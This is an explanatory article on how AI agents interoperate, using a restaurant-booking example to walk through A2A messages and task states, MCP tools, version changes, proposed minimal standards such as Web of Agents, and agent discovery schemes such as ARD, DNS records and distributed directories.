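The two security fields specify what kind of credential the assistant must present. A2A leaves issuing credentials to other systems. The bistro uses OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. The diner signs in, and the assistant receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to every request. The server must reject a request if the token is missing or invalid. A restaurant could also omit these fields and answer anyone, or require a token only for certain skills, so that strangers could ask about allergens but not book. The token links the request to an account, but it does not show whether the account's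 owner authorised this particular booking, which a later section discusses.

### From request to reservation

The assistant now sends its first message to the address on the card:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: bistro.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer token-for-this-diner

{ "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [ { "text": "Table for two on Friday 11 December at 7pm,
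      or 7.30 if 7 is full. One guest is coeliac.
      A deposit of up to £20 is fine." } ] } }
```

`ROLE_USER` marks a message from the calling side, even if a program wrote it. The bistro's server could answer with a plain message, which *Life of a Task*, a page of A2A's documentation, recommends for short, self-contained exchanges such as a question about opening hours. For a booking it opens a task instead, a record with its own ID that both sides can refer to until the work ends. By default the server doesn't reply until the task has finished or paused. Here it pauses, because seven o'clock is full:

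```
{ "task": {
    "id": "task-58",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [ { "text": "7pm is full. 7.30 is free, with a £20
          deposit, refundable until 24 hours before.
          Shall I book it?" } ] } } } }
```

The assistant compares the offer with what the diner authorised and finds that it fits. It sends a second message, "Yes, please book 7.30", with the task's ID so that the server knows which request the answer belongs to. The server replies:

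```
{ "task": {
    "id": "task-58",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [ {
      "artifactId": "a-1",
      "name": "Reservation",
      "parts": [ { "data": {
        "reference": "BX42", "guests": 2,
        "time": "2026-12-11T19:30:00Z", "deposit": 20 } } ] } ] } }
```

A2A calls what a task produces an artifact, which here is the reservation. A2A has no message for paying, so the deposit has to be paid another way, such as through a payment page. If the manager had to approve the booking by hand, the assistant could ask for an immediate reply and then check the task from time to time, or give the bistro an address to send updates to when the task changed.

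A task can be in any of eight states, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers. (A ninth value means that the state is unknown.)

| State | What it could mean at the bistro | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the request | No |
| Working | The agent is looking for a table | No |
| Input required | The agent needs an answer, such as yes or no to 7.30 | No, paused |
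| Auth required | The agent needs a permission, such as the diner's approval of the deposit | No, paused |
| Completed | The agent has finished successfully | Yes |
| Failed | The task ended in an error, perhaps because the reservation system was down | Yes |
| Canceled | The task stopped before it was complete | Yes |
| Rejected | The agent declined, perhaps because the party was too large | Yes |

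Once a task reaches a final state, the server must refuse any further messages to it. If the diner later wants eight o'clock, the assistant has to open a new task, which can share the old one's context ID so that the bistro's agent can connect the two. A2A's Cancel Task command stops work in progress but has no effect on a completed task, so the assistant must also open a new task to cancel the dinner. Even for work in progress, the specification doesn't guarantee that cancelling will succeed.

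### A black box by design

The assistant didn't see how the bistro's agent found the table, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. According to Ghumare, the caller gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

This is attractive to a business such as the bistro, which can keep its rules for allocating tables private and change its model or software supplier without telling anyone. It doesn't even need a model. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) shows developers how to turn an ordinary script into an A2A agent. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, builds an agent that returns the same greeting to every message. When asked about the role of protocols in the agentic economy, the agent replied "Hello from A2A Agent", which was a valid exchange under the protocol.

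The drawback is that the caller has to place a great deal of trust in the receiving agent. The assistant can't choose which of the bistro's skills to use. Workato's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for a business automation product, explains that the caller can only send a message, and the receiving agent picks the skill based on the message's content. The receiving agent may also pass the work to a third agent that the diner has never heard of.

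Opacity caused trouble even inside one company. Eon, which runs a cloud data platform, used A2A to connect an in-house assistant with three specialist agents. Its engineers report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry who was asking, or enough about an answer's source for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A over writing a separate interface for each specialist. Eon could fix both problems because it controlled all the agents. A diner's assistant and a bistro share no engineering team, so they would need to agree on a fix with everyone else.

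### MCP, and services with no agent

A restaurant can also let agents in without having one of its own. With MCP, which Anthropic began in 2024, the bistro would run an MCP server with a list of tools, which are functions that a program can call. One entry might be:

```
{ "name": "reserve_table",
  "description": "Book a table. Takes a deposit of £10 per guest.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
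    "properties": {
      "guests": { "type": "integer" },
      "time":   { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["guests", "time"] } }
```

The MCP client, which is part of the diner's assistant, fetches the list and passes it to the assistant's language model. When the model decides to book, it produces values for `guests` and `time`. The client sends them to the server, which runs the function and returns the result. All the judgement happens on the client's side, and the server doesn't have or need the reason for the booking.

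According to Addy Osmani's *Lesson 14*, a caller using MCP names a function and supplies the inputs, while a caller using A2A states a goal and leaves the other agent to work out how to reach it.

Using tools alone has several advantages for a small restaurant. The diner's assistant already has a capable model, so the restaurant needn't pay to run a second one. Ordinary code checks the party size and sets the deposit, and it can't be persuaded to give a discount. The fixed fields also leave less room for misunderstanding. A second tool for finding free tables removes much of the apparent need for negotiation, because the assistant can see that seven o'clock is full and try half past without revealing that the diner would accept a later time or pay up to £20.

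An agent becomes useful when a request won't fit into a tool's fields. A party of forty might want a set menu that accommodates three allergies, and the chef might need until tomorrow to think about it. A2A lets the bistro's agent ask questions and keep the task open overnight. The bistro may also prefer an agent because a tool that lists free tables shows every caller, including competitors, how busy the restaurant is.

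When A2A appeared, some developers asked why they couldn't wrap an agent in an MCP tool with one field for a plain-English message. In its own comparison of the two protocols, the A2A Protocol project accepts that an agent could offer its well-defined skills in MCP's style, and claims an advantage for A2A mainly in flexible work that takes several steps. By that reasoning, an agent hardly needs A2A to book a table for two, but probably does for the party of forty.

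The project presents the two protocols as complementary. In its example, a customer's agent uses A2A to discuss a fault with a car repair shop, the mechanic's agent uses MCP to operate diagnostic tools, and the shop's agents use A2A to deal with parts suppliers. Similarly, the bistro's agent could use A2A to communicate with the diner's assistant and MCP to connect to the reservation system, without the assistant seeing the MCP connection.

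### Version 1.0 and the agents left behind

The A2A project froze version 1.0 of the specification on 12 March 2026, and this still appears to be the current version as of December 2026. According to Ghumare, almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

Most of the changes are tidying, but software is unforgiving about tidying. Here is the main part of the same message in the previous version, 0.3, and then in 1.0:

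```
{ "role": "user",
  "parts": [ { "kind": "text", "text": "Table for two" } ] }

{ "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [ { "text": "Table for two" } ] }
```

The names of commands and task states also changed. On the Agent Card, an ordered list called `supportedInterfaces` replaced the single address called `url`. A more substantial addition lets a client ask the server for a list of its tasks. Ghumare points out in the second part of his guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, that a client that lost its task IDs previously lost the work too.

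*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tested whether clients and servers on versions 0.3 and 1.0 could work together. The test used a client for each version and three servers, one for 0.3, one for 1.0, and one for 1.0 with support for 0.3 switched on. Five of the six pairings worked. The 0.3 client failed with the server that supported only 1.0. It fetched the server's card, didn't find `url` where 0.3 puts it, and stopped with an error before sending any messages.

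The fix takes a few lines of code, but support for old clients is off by default, so the new server's owner has to know to turn it on. A bistro that upgraded its agent without changing this setting would lose customers whose assistants still used 0.3. It might not notice, because it would only see assistants read the card and leave. The test was also easy, since the agent only says hello and every client and server came from the same Python toolkit. We can therefore infer little from the results about long tasks or software from different makers.

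Those makers have moved at different speeds. The project's JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. Quarkus, a Java software project, announced that the Java team would not support version 0.3, but its *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* reports that the team later added a compatibility layer. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for a commercial service, still describes a version 0.3 card. Workato's product still looks for the card at `agent.json`, a path that A2A abandoned in July 2025, so it would find the bistro only if the bistro kept a copy of its card there.

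Making these changes early is defensible, since the Internet's slow move to IPv6 suggests that they only get harder as more people depend on a protocol. The specification now also includes a promise to keep old names working until the next major version. Still, the owner of a walled garden could manage such changes much more easily by announcing a date, testing every agent against the new version and excluding any that failed, much as ARPA did with its contractors in 1983. On an open network nobody can set the date, so servers may have to support old versions for years.

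### What a valid message leaves open

Software on both sides could check every message in the bistro booking against A2A's rules and find no errors, yet the final result gives the deposit as `20`, with no currency and no indication of whether it is per table or per guest. A2A accepts any data there. The result also doesn't mention the coeliac guest. The bistro's agent may have left a note for the kitchen or ignored that part of the message, and "completed" could mean either.

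A2A's core has no counterpart to FIPA's ontology field, but it allows extensions, which are extra rules that an agent lists on its card and can require callers to follow. Restaurants could agree on a booking extension that required a currency, a basis for the deposit and a list of allergies. Somebody would still have to write the extension and persuade restaurants to adopt it, as with FIPA's vocabularies.

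It is also unclear whether anyone has made a binding promise. None of A2A's eleven operations makes an offer, accepts one or transfers money. Whether the assistant's "yes" and the bistro's "completed" form a binding agreement between the diner and the restaurant depends on the law and on any terms they accepted elsewhere.

If the bistro kept the £20 after a timely cancellation, the diner might have no evidence of the refund terms except the assistant's own log, which the bistro could dispute. The bistro stated those terms only in a message, and the specification warns against relying on messages for critical information. It lets the server decide which messages to keep in the task's history, and it provides signatures for Agent Cards but not for messages. A cautious assistant would ask for the terms to appear in the artifact. The bistro might also want a signed acceptance, which would take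 another extension.

A dropped connection can also lead to a double booking. Suppose the connection drops just after the assistant sends its first message, and it doesn't know whether the message arrived. If it sends the message again, the server may open a second task, because only the server can create task IDs. The specification allows the server to recognise a repeated message by its ID but doesn't require it to. Repeating the final "yes" is safer, since the server must refuse messages to a task that is already complete. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking for a list of its tasks before it tries again, but it doesn't have to. A2A has no rule about who pays if the diner ends up with two tables and two deposits.

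Arguably, a message protocol doesn't need to handle any of this. HTTP doesn't define a sale either, and people have bought things over it for thirty years, with shops' terms, card companies and courts dealing with the mistakes. But those buyers usually saw the price on a page and pressed a button to confirm. When agents deal with each other, the diner may do neither, so it is harder to establish afterwards what anyone agreed to.

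The owner of a closed marketplace can define "deposit" for everyone, keep the authoritative log, hold the money until the meal, and refund the diner before arguing with the restaurant. It would charge a fee, which many diners and restaurants might think worth paying. On an open network, a diner who is £20 short may have to pursue the bistro, the company that supplied its agent and the maker of the assistant, and each can plausibly blame the other two.

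## What is the least that all agents must have in common?

The diner's assistant could book a table because it and the bistro's agent both used A2A. An assistant built for another protocol might have fetched the same card but failed to book. *Position: Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) compares eight designs for connecting agents, including A2A and MCP, and finds that none could work with the others. It proposes a minimal standard, called Web of Agents, under which all agents would share four things borrowed from the Web. Everything else could differ between protocols.

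### Four things borrowed from the Web

*Messaging.* Agents would send each other ordinary HTTP requests, using GET to fetch information and POST to deliver a message. An agent could then share a server with a website and use the encryption and sign-in methods that websites already have. Sharma and colleagues consider two extra layers excessive for a common standard: JSON-RPC, a format for calling a named function on another computer, and WebSockets, which keep a connection open in both directions. They criticised A2A for choosing JSON-RPC. Version 1.0 of A2A now also allows plain HTTP with JSON, which the bistro used, but doesn't require it, so two agents that both follow A2A may still have no messaging method in common.

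*Interaction documents.* Each agent would publish an explanation of what it does, what it needs to be told and what it returns, in any format. The bistro could use a structured file or write: "We seat parties of up to eight. Tell us the date, the time and any allergies. The deposit is £10 a head." The document replaces the fixed schemas of KQML and FIPA, and is less rigid than A2A's card, which has set fields. But the caller needs a language model, since an ordinary script can read a set field but not a paragraph of English. Sharma and colleagues expect agents to use structured formats where precision matters, and to ask each other questions when a document is unclear.

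*State.* HTTP treats each request separately, so the bistro's server needs a way to connect "Yes, please book 7.30" with the offer it made a minute earlier. Websites do this with cookies. The server issues a session ID at the first contact, and the browser returns it with every later request. Agents would do the same, and would keep longer-term information, such as a regular customer's allergies, in a database of their choice. Sharma and colleagues see no need for new memory systems built for agents.

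*Discovery.* Each agent would have a URL and describe itself at a well-known address, so that search engines could find it. This would replace closed networks and registries that people maintain by hand. A2A already works this way, but according to the W3C Community Group, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses a different path, so a search engine has to check both.

### 200 lines of code and a few milliseconds

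To test the idea, Sharma and colleagues modified the published code of A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), and Agora, a research protocol from Oxford. Each protocol needed about 200 lines of changes. Agents on different protocols could then find each other and hold a conversation, and agents on the same protocol could still work together.

They also measured an average delay of 3.3 seconds with one A2A agent and one ACP agent, not counting the time the language model took to write its answer.

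| Protocol | Before | After | Increase | Increase as a share of model time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.17 ms | 10.4 ms | 1.23 ms (13.4%) | 0.04% |
| ACP | 93.04 ms | 96.02 ms | 2.98 ms (3.2%) | 0.09% |

A 13% increase sounds like a lot, but it is about a thousandth of a second, and no diner would notice.

*The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when it compared A2A with NLIP, a standard for sending natural language over the Web's ordinary infrastructure. On a job that included a language model, NLIP averaged 778 ms and A2A's software kit 859 ms. On a light step that only called a search service, the figures were 8 ms and 66 ms. A different A2A kit took 32 ms for that step, so a good part of the gap came from the software rather than the protocol. The overhead could add up in a job with hundreds of light steps, but booking a table doesn't take that many.

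So the four things take little work to add, but the test is much weaker evidence that they are enough. One team modified all three protocols, so nobody had to work with another team's interpretation of the standard. IBM's ACP has since merged into A2A, which leaves one fewer network to connect. The biggest omission is that Sharma and colleagues don't report how often agents misread each other's interaction documents, although these free-form documents are the part of the design most open to error.

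Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 protocols and found that most can deliver a request and check its format, but offer little support for clarifying it or confirming what it meant. A human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield will ask which Springfield. A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask a question like this, but that helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

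### The few terms that cost money

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy called Agora. Two agents start out in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they agree on a "protocol document", a plain-text description of a fixed format, and each writes code to handle it. The document's identifier is its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing even one word produces a different hash, and no central body has to assign identifiers.

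In one demonstration, a tour company's agent and a weather agent agreed that the request would contain a place and a date, and that the reply would give the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Negotiating this and writing the code cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in ordinary language cost about 2 cents, so the agreement saved money by the third use. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 when they used ordinary language throughout. These figures reflect 2024 prices and models, so the ratio of nearly five to one is more useful than the sums. The saving depends on repetition, and a diner's assistant may book at a given bistro only once. The assistant would save money mainly if many restaurants used the same document.

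Protocol documents could also help with disputes. Suppose the bistro publishes a document stating that the deposit is in pounds and covers the whole table. If the assistant cites the document's hash when it accepts, neither side can later claim that they agreed to different wording, though they might still disagree about what the wording means.

A standard for restaurant bookings might need to define only five terms: the deposit amount, the currency, whether the deposit is per table or per guest, the refund deadline, and which message counts as acceptance. Sharma and colleagues' standard defines none of them, which is reasonable for questions about opening hours but not for deposits.

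### MCP's experience with sessions

MCP used sessions much like the ones Sharma and colleagues propose until it dropped them in July 2026. A server could issue a session ID, which the client then had to return with each request. According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the specification never defined when a session began or ended, so each client used its own rule. ChatGPT opened a new session for each tool call, so a shopping basket stored in the session was gone by the next call. Most desktop programs opened one session at launch and kept it until they closed, so separate conversations could share a basket. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of a worse result, in which instructions from one conversation influence another.

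A clearer definition would not have solved everything. Alexander gives the example of several agents shopping for one order, which need a shared basket but separate browsers. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, and if they don't, they lose the shared basket.

In MCP's simpler replacement, the server creates a basket and returns an ID, which the model includes in later calls. The agents in the example can share one basket ID and have separate browser IDs. A2A's task IDs do a similar job in the bistro booking. But the model has to keep track of the IDs, and it may lose one when software shortens a long conversation to save space.

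This weakens the argument that agents can safely reuse whatever works for websites, because a browser usually has one user, while an assistant may be running several helpers in several conversations. The blueprint is still workable, since passing an ID in a message is as ordinary a Web technique as a cookie. MCP's session rules were also too minimal, because they left out what server developers most needed to know.

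### Translators, or one protocol for everyone

Developers could write translators between the existing protocols instead of agreeing on a minimal standard. With *n* protocols, connecting every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translators, so the eight designs that Sharma and colleagues compared would need 28. A change to any one of the eight could break seven translators, and adding a ninth protocol would require eight more. With a shared standard, each protocol needs only one adaptation.

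The figure of 28 somewhat overstates the case against translators. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that two of the eight protocols, MCP and agents.json, don't carry messages between agents. That leaves six protocols and 15 pairs, or five protocols and 10 pairs now that IBM's protocol has merged with A2A. Their other objections to translators don't depend on the count. Translators go out of date as protocols change, and they give attackers another target, as bridges between blockchains have done.

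*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) makes the best case for translators. It argues that language models can now write them on demand, reducing weeks of engineering to a few prompts. A company can't prevent this by refusing to offer an API, because an agent can operate its website. The paper cites WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. This is good evidence that agents can use websites, but only indirect evidence that they can translate accurately between protocols.

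Marro and Torr warn that a model may leave out a field or match two fields that mean different things, corrupting the data without causing an error. For instance, a translator could turn the bistro's deposit of `20` into £20 per guest, and both sides' software would accept it. Marro and Torr recommend translators as a safeguard alongside open protocols, in case the protocols fail to converge.

The two proposals are more similar than they look. If the bistro describes itself in free-form English, the assistant's model has to translate that description into a request, so Sharma and colleagues have moved the translator inside the assistant. One advantage of a separate translator is that a person can check the code once and reuse it, whereas a model that rereads the document each time may interpret it differently.

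The other route is for everyone to adopt one full protocol. Sharma and colleagues reject this because it would stifle innovation, and they cite OSI's defeat by TCP/IP. But TCP/IP was also a single set of standards that everyone adopted, as was HTTP. OSI lacked working software, which A2A has, and agent developers seem to be converging on common protocols. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) already describes MCP and A2A as de facto standards, and *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) reports that both now belong to the same foundation. If every agent ends up using A2A, there will be little need for a minimal standard that connects different protocols.

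The owner of a walled garden needs fewer translators than an open network does. It can connect eight protocols with eight translators, each converting one protocol to and from the owner's format, instead of the 28 needed to translate between every pair. The bistro also needs only one connection to reach every assistant in the marketplace, though relying on that connection makes it harder to leave.

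### Designs that specify more

ANP's developers think four shared things are too few for agents that don't know each other. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) starts from the principle that nobody on the network should be fully trusted by default, so the protocol's lowest layer handles identity and encryption. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), which leads to a file containing a public key that other agents use to check its signature. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a caller looks up the identifier, checks the file and reads the agent's description before sending a request. An optional layer lets the two agents negotiate which protocol to use next, much as Agora does.

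Sharma and colleagues leave identity to existing methods such as OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another. The W3C Community Group objects that OAuth assumes an authorisation server that both sides recognise. In its example, an assistant that books a trip through three platforms would have to register with each of them beforehand, or all of them would have to trust the same identity provider. With DIDs, each agent publishes its own key and needs no prior arrangement. This is probably the best argument for a fuller standard. If the standard says nothing about identity, a few large sign-in providers may fill the gap, and an open network would then depend on them. (A later section examines how well the identity schemes work.)

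Protocols with more features are slower. *ProtocolBench* (2025) reports that A2A and ACP were both significantly faster than ANP and Agora in a high-throughput test. It recommends lighter protocols for complex, structured jobs where one organisation runs all the agents, but ANP was not designed for that situation. A bistro that deals with strangers might accept some delay to know who is calling.

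LMOS, from the Eclipse Foundation, specifies still more. Of the eight designs, Sharma and colleagues credit only LMOS with identity, messaging, discovery and state management together, but they criticise it as a "maximalist" design that amounts to an operating system for language models. Developers who adopt LMOS don't have to pick four parts and make them fit, but they have to take on a great deal before they know whether anyone else will. The same problem left OWL-S with so few users.

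Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, wants agents to leave HTTP altogether. He has four complaints about it:

- Network equipment can't tell an agent's request from a person's.
- HTTP's commands, such as GET and POST, describe operations on resources and can't express a purpose such as booking.
- A request has no built-in way to show which agent sent it, or who is accountable for that agent.
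- HTTP treats requests as isolated, while agents' work comes in connected sequences.

AGTP would have its own commands, including BOOK, DELEGATE and ESCALATE, and every request would identify the agent. Hood argues against extending HTTP instead, because a new HTTP command needs consensus across the IETF and has to work with decades of older software. He also says adding fields to HTTP can't make agent traffic visible to network equipment.

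MCP's latest revision is fairly direct evidence against that last claim. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, every request over HTTP now names its operation and tool in the headers, so equipment can route it without reading the message. A separate protocol would also identify only the agents that chose to use it. A bot built to grab every free table could keep using HTTP and look like a person. Hood's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. He notes that his pending patent applications may cover some of its extensions, though he offers a royalty-free licence.

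A2A defines its operations separately from how messages are sent, so developers can try a more cautious experiment, replacing HTTP and keeping the rest. AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* replaces HTTP with an experimental system of encrypted sessions. If HTTP turns out to be a bad fit for agents, developers could switch later without starting again.

### Is it too early?

One objection about timing is that nobody yet knows what agents will need, so developers should experiment and let the best protocol win. In *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026), the technology journalist Branscombe describes today's many protocols partly in these terms, as a burst of experiments before a die-off. Sharma and colleagues reply that the winner of such a contest may not be open. Messaging apps competed freely, and several became very popular, but their users mostly can't message each other. Sharma and colleagues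 add that A2A may become influential but isn't inherently neutral.

Later events support both sides. IBM's protocol merged into A2A without anyone imposing a minimal standard, and A2A moved from Google to a foundation, which weakens the comparison with messaging apps. But Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, still described "a land grab in progress" on 1 December 2026. He runs two companies in the field, so he has a stake in the outcome.

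The other objection is that early standards slow progress. Sharma and colleagues accept that they can, but reply that their proposed standard is small and extensible, as HTTP and HTML were. MCP's sessions are a difficult case for this reply, because they were a mistake in one of the four things the proposal would have everyone share, and the mistake took more than a year of use to become clear.

Removing sessions probably broke little. Alexander reports that in an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session ID in their own code and only 2.5% used it to store application data. The MCP project has since promised to wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. That policy protects developers, but it will also make future mistakes slower to undo.

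The right time to standardize therefore differs between parts of the blueprint. HTTP and URLs are safe to settle now, since most agent protocols already rely on them and AGTP's alternative has little support. Sessions were not ready, and free-form interaction documents need a proper test of how often agents misread them. The meaning of a deposit is more urgent, because assistants are already making bookings, and until somebody settles the terms, each misunderstanding will cost a diner or a restaurant money.

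## How would agents find one another, and who would control the search?

In the bistro example, the assistant already had a domain name to start from, but diners are usually less specific. Suppose a visitor to Vienna asks for a table tonight and lets the assistant choose the restaurant. The assistant then has to find an agent that can make the booking. Finding agents in other organisations currently requires a proprietary directory or manual set-up, according to *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026).

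Agents can find one another in four main ways: through a registry whose owner chooses the entries, a search engine that crawls the Web for agents, records in the domain name system, or a directory spread over many computers. None of these tracks which restaurants have a free table tonight. At best they give the assistant a shortlist, and it then has to ask each agent on the list.

### Curated registries

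The owner of a curated registry keeps a list of approved agents. An assistant sends the registry a description of the agent it needs, such as "an agent that can book a table in Vienna tonight", and the registry's software returns the addresses of matching agents. The owner decides which agents to admit, which to remove and how to order the results.

GitHub's Agent Finder, which opened in June 2026, works roughly like this. It searches either GitHub's catalog of public tools and agents or a private catalog that a company keeps for its staff. It serves programmers, so the Vienna query would probably find nothing. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) also classifies the MCP Registry as a centralised design, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID as a directory for a single company's agents.

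The owner can let software decide which agents to admit. APIs.io's *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) describes a registry for agents that call other companies' services. An agent registers itself by sending the address of its Agent Card, without an account or a password, and gets in if the card passes three checks. The registry fetches the card again every night and treats the agent as dead after three failures in a row. This is cheap to run, but the checks only test the card's format, so they can't show whether the agent does its job.

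### Search engines that crawl for agents

The main proposal for a search engine is Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) sets out in an early draft. A Beisl, as the Viennese call a tavern, would publish a catalog at the well-known address `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`, with an entry like this:

```
{ "identifier": "urn:ai:beisl.example:reservations",
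  "displayName": "Beisl Reservations",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://beisl.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
  "description": "Books tables at a tavern in Vienna.",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "book a table in Vienna tonight",
    "dinner for four near the Naschmarkt" ] }
```

Search services crawl the Web for these catalogs and index them. The assistant sends its request to one in plain English and can limit the results to A2A agents. The service may convert the request and the sample queries into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, so that "dinner" can match "table". It returns the best matches, ten by default, each with an address and a relevance score from 0 to 100. The assistant then fetches the Beisl's Agent Card and asks for a table.

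The assistant can also tell the service to query other services and merge their results, or to return the addresses of other services, such as one that covers only Austrian restaurants.

Anyone with a website can publish an entry, and only the site's owner can take it down. But each search service decides which entries to index and how to rank them.

Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Salesforce, released ARD on 17 June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Meta are not among them, although the project's website explains how to connect ChatGPT and Claude. Version 0.91 of the *ARD Specification*, from 26 August, was still a proposal. It changed how entries declare their vocabulary but left existing catalogs valid.

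Google has since added an ARD check to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites, as *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reports. Site owners who care about their Lighthouse results may publish a catalog just to pass the check.

So far there is little to crawl. In September 2026 APIs.io could find only 226 Agent Cards among the API providers it follows, while OpenTable has about 60,000 restaurants. It judged 160 of the cards valid. Of the 56 that clearly failed, 53 lacked a field called `protocolVersion`. (Version 1.0 of A2A puts that field inside `supportedInterfaces`, so a checker that looked only at the top level would fail a correct card. APIs.io doesn't specify where it looks.)

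### Records in the domain name system

Programs already use a directory, the domain name system (DNS), to turn a domain name into a server's address. A domain's owner can also publish other short records there. The networking company Infoblox started DNS-AID, a project that uses these records to describe agents. The Linux Foundation (2026) adopted the project in May, with Cloudflare and GoDaddy among the first members.

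DNS can't answer the Vienna query on its own, because it looks up records for a known name and can't list every restaurant in Vienna. The assistant needs a domain to start from. It might know of a local dining guide, in which case ARD allows it to find the address of the guide's search service in a DNS record. That service chooses which restaurant to suggest, in this case the Beisl. DNS works well for the remaining steps. The assistant looks up the Beisl's domain, gets the agent's address and the protocol it uses, checks a signature that shows the record came from the domain's owner, and connects.

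*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) makes the technical case for DNS. It estimates that everything an assistant needs to contact an agent would take about 1,026 bytes, within the 1,232 that fit comfortably in a single DNS reply. Few agents were available to measure, so the estimate combines the lengths of ordinary API addresses with the tool names of MCP servers. About 1% of the servers with detectable tools had more than 1,900 characters of tool names, too many to fit. The authors work for Verisign, which runs the .com registry and has an obvious interest in agents using DNS. They say they evaluate only what happens after the assistant has chosen an agent.

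The domain's owner adds and removes the records, although a registrar can suspend the whole domain. Nobody ranks anything.

The IETF has divided the work in a similar way. Its DAWN effort had wider aims in July 2026, when the IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities* gave the main use case as finding an agent "with specific capabilities". The charter it approved in October, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes ranking, open-ended search and choosing an agent by what it can do. An assistant could use the result to look up which agents the Beisl's domain has, but not to search for restaurants in Vienna.

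*Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an early DAWN draft, has authors from China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Infoblox. DAWN's early drafts also had authors from Huawei. The group is active but only about six weeks old, and it has yet to write its standards. Its narrow scope probably improves its chances of finishing them, but it also means that the IETF will have nothing to offer on ranking for some time, while companies build their own ranking systems.

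GoDaddy's Agent Name Service, which adds certificates and a public log of registrations to DNS, joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November. According to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), the service already works with ARD and with AGNTCY's directory.

### Distributed directories

AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco started, spreads its directory over many organisations' servers. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) explains how a search works:

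1. The assistant translates the request into a skill from a fixed classification, perhaps `reservations.restaurant`. The directory rejects queries that don't name a skill.
2. It computes a hash of that skill, which determines which computers in the network hold the matching entry. One of them returns the identifier of a list.
3. The assistant fetches the list, which contains the identifiers of every record with that skill. If it also wants a particular industry or feature, it fetches those lists and keeps only the records that appear in all of them.
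4. It looks up which servers hold the remaining records, downloads them, and checks that each still matches its identifier, which is a hash of the contents.

The word "Vienna" is also a problem here, because the directory doesn't index free-form tags. Unless somebody has added Vienna to the classification, the assistant may have to download and read records for restaurants all over the world. Whoever maintains the classification therefore has some control over what people can find.

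An organisation can run its own server and publish records without asking a central authority. It withdraws a record by publishing a new list that omits that record. The base design does not specify the order of results, so the assistant must sort them or pay someone else to do so. Version 1.5, which AGNTCY (2026) described in June, can list its records in ARD's format, but ARD's ranked search was still a planned feature.

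*Beyond DNS* (2025), from MIT's NANDA project, predicts billions or trillions of agents, some of which move between servers within milliseconds, and argues that DNS would struggle to keep up. NANDA would instead keep a very small index in which each entry points to a separate file of "AgentFacts", such as the agent's current addresses and signed statements about its abilities. For the Vienna query, the assistant would find the Beisl in the index, fetch its AgentFacts, check who signed the statement that it takes bookings, and connect. A tavern's agent has little reason to move every few milliseconds, so the argument against DNS applies better to short-lived agents that other agents create.

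*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes an index that is so far a fairly ordinary registry. People can browse it on a website, and owners manage their own entries and can sign in with a Google account. NANDA has less visible industry support than ARD or AGNTCY, and in June 2026 Seethiraju and colleagues still listed it among the systems they planned to evaluate.

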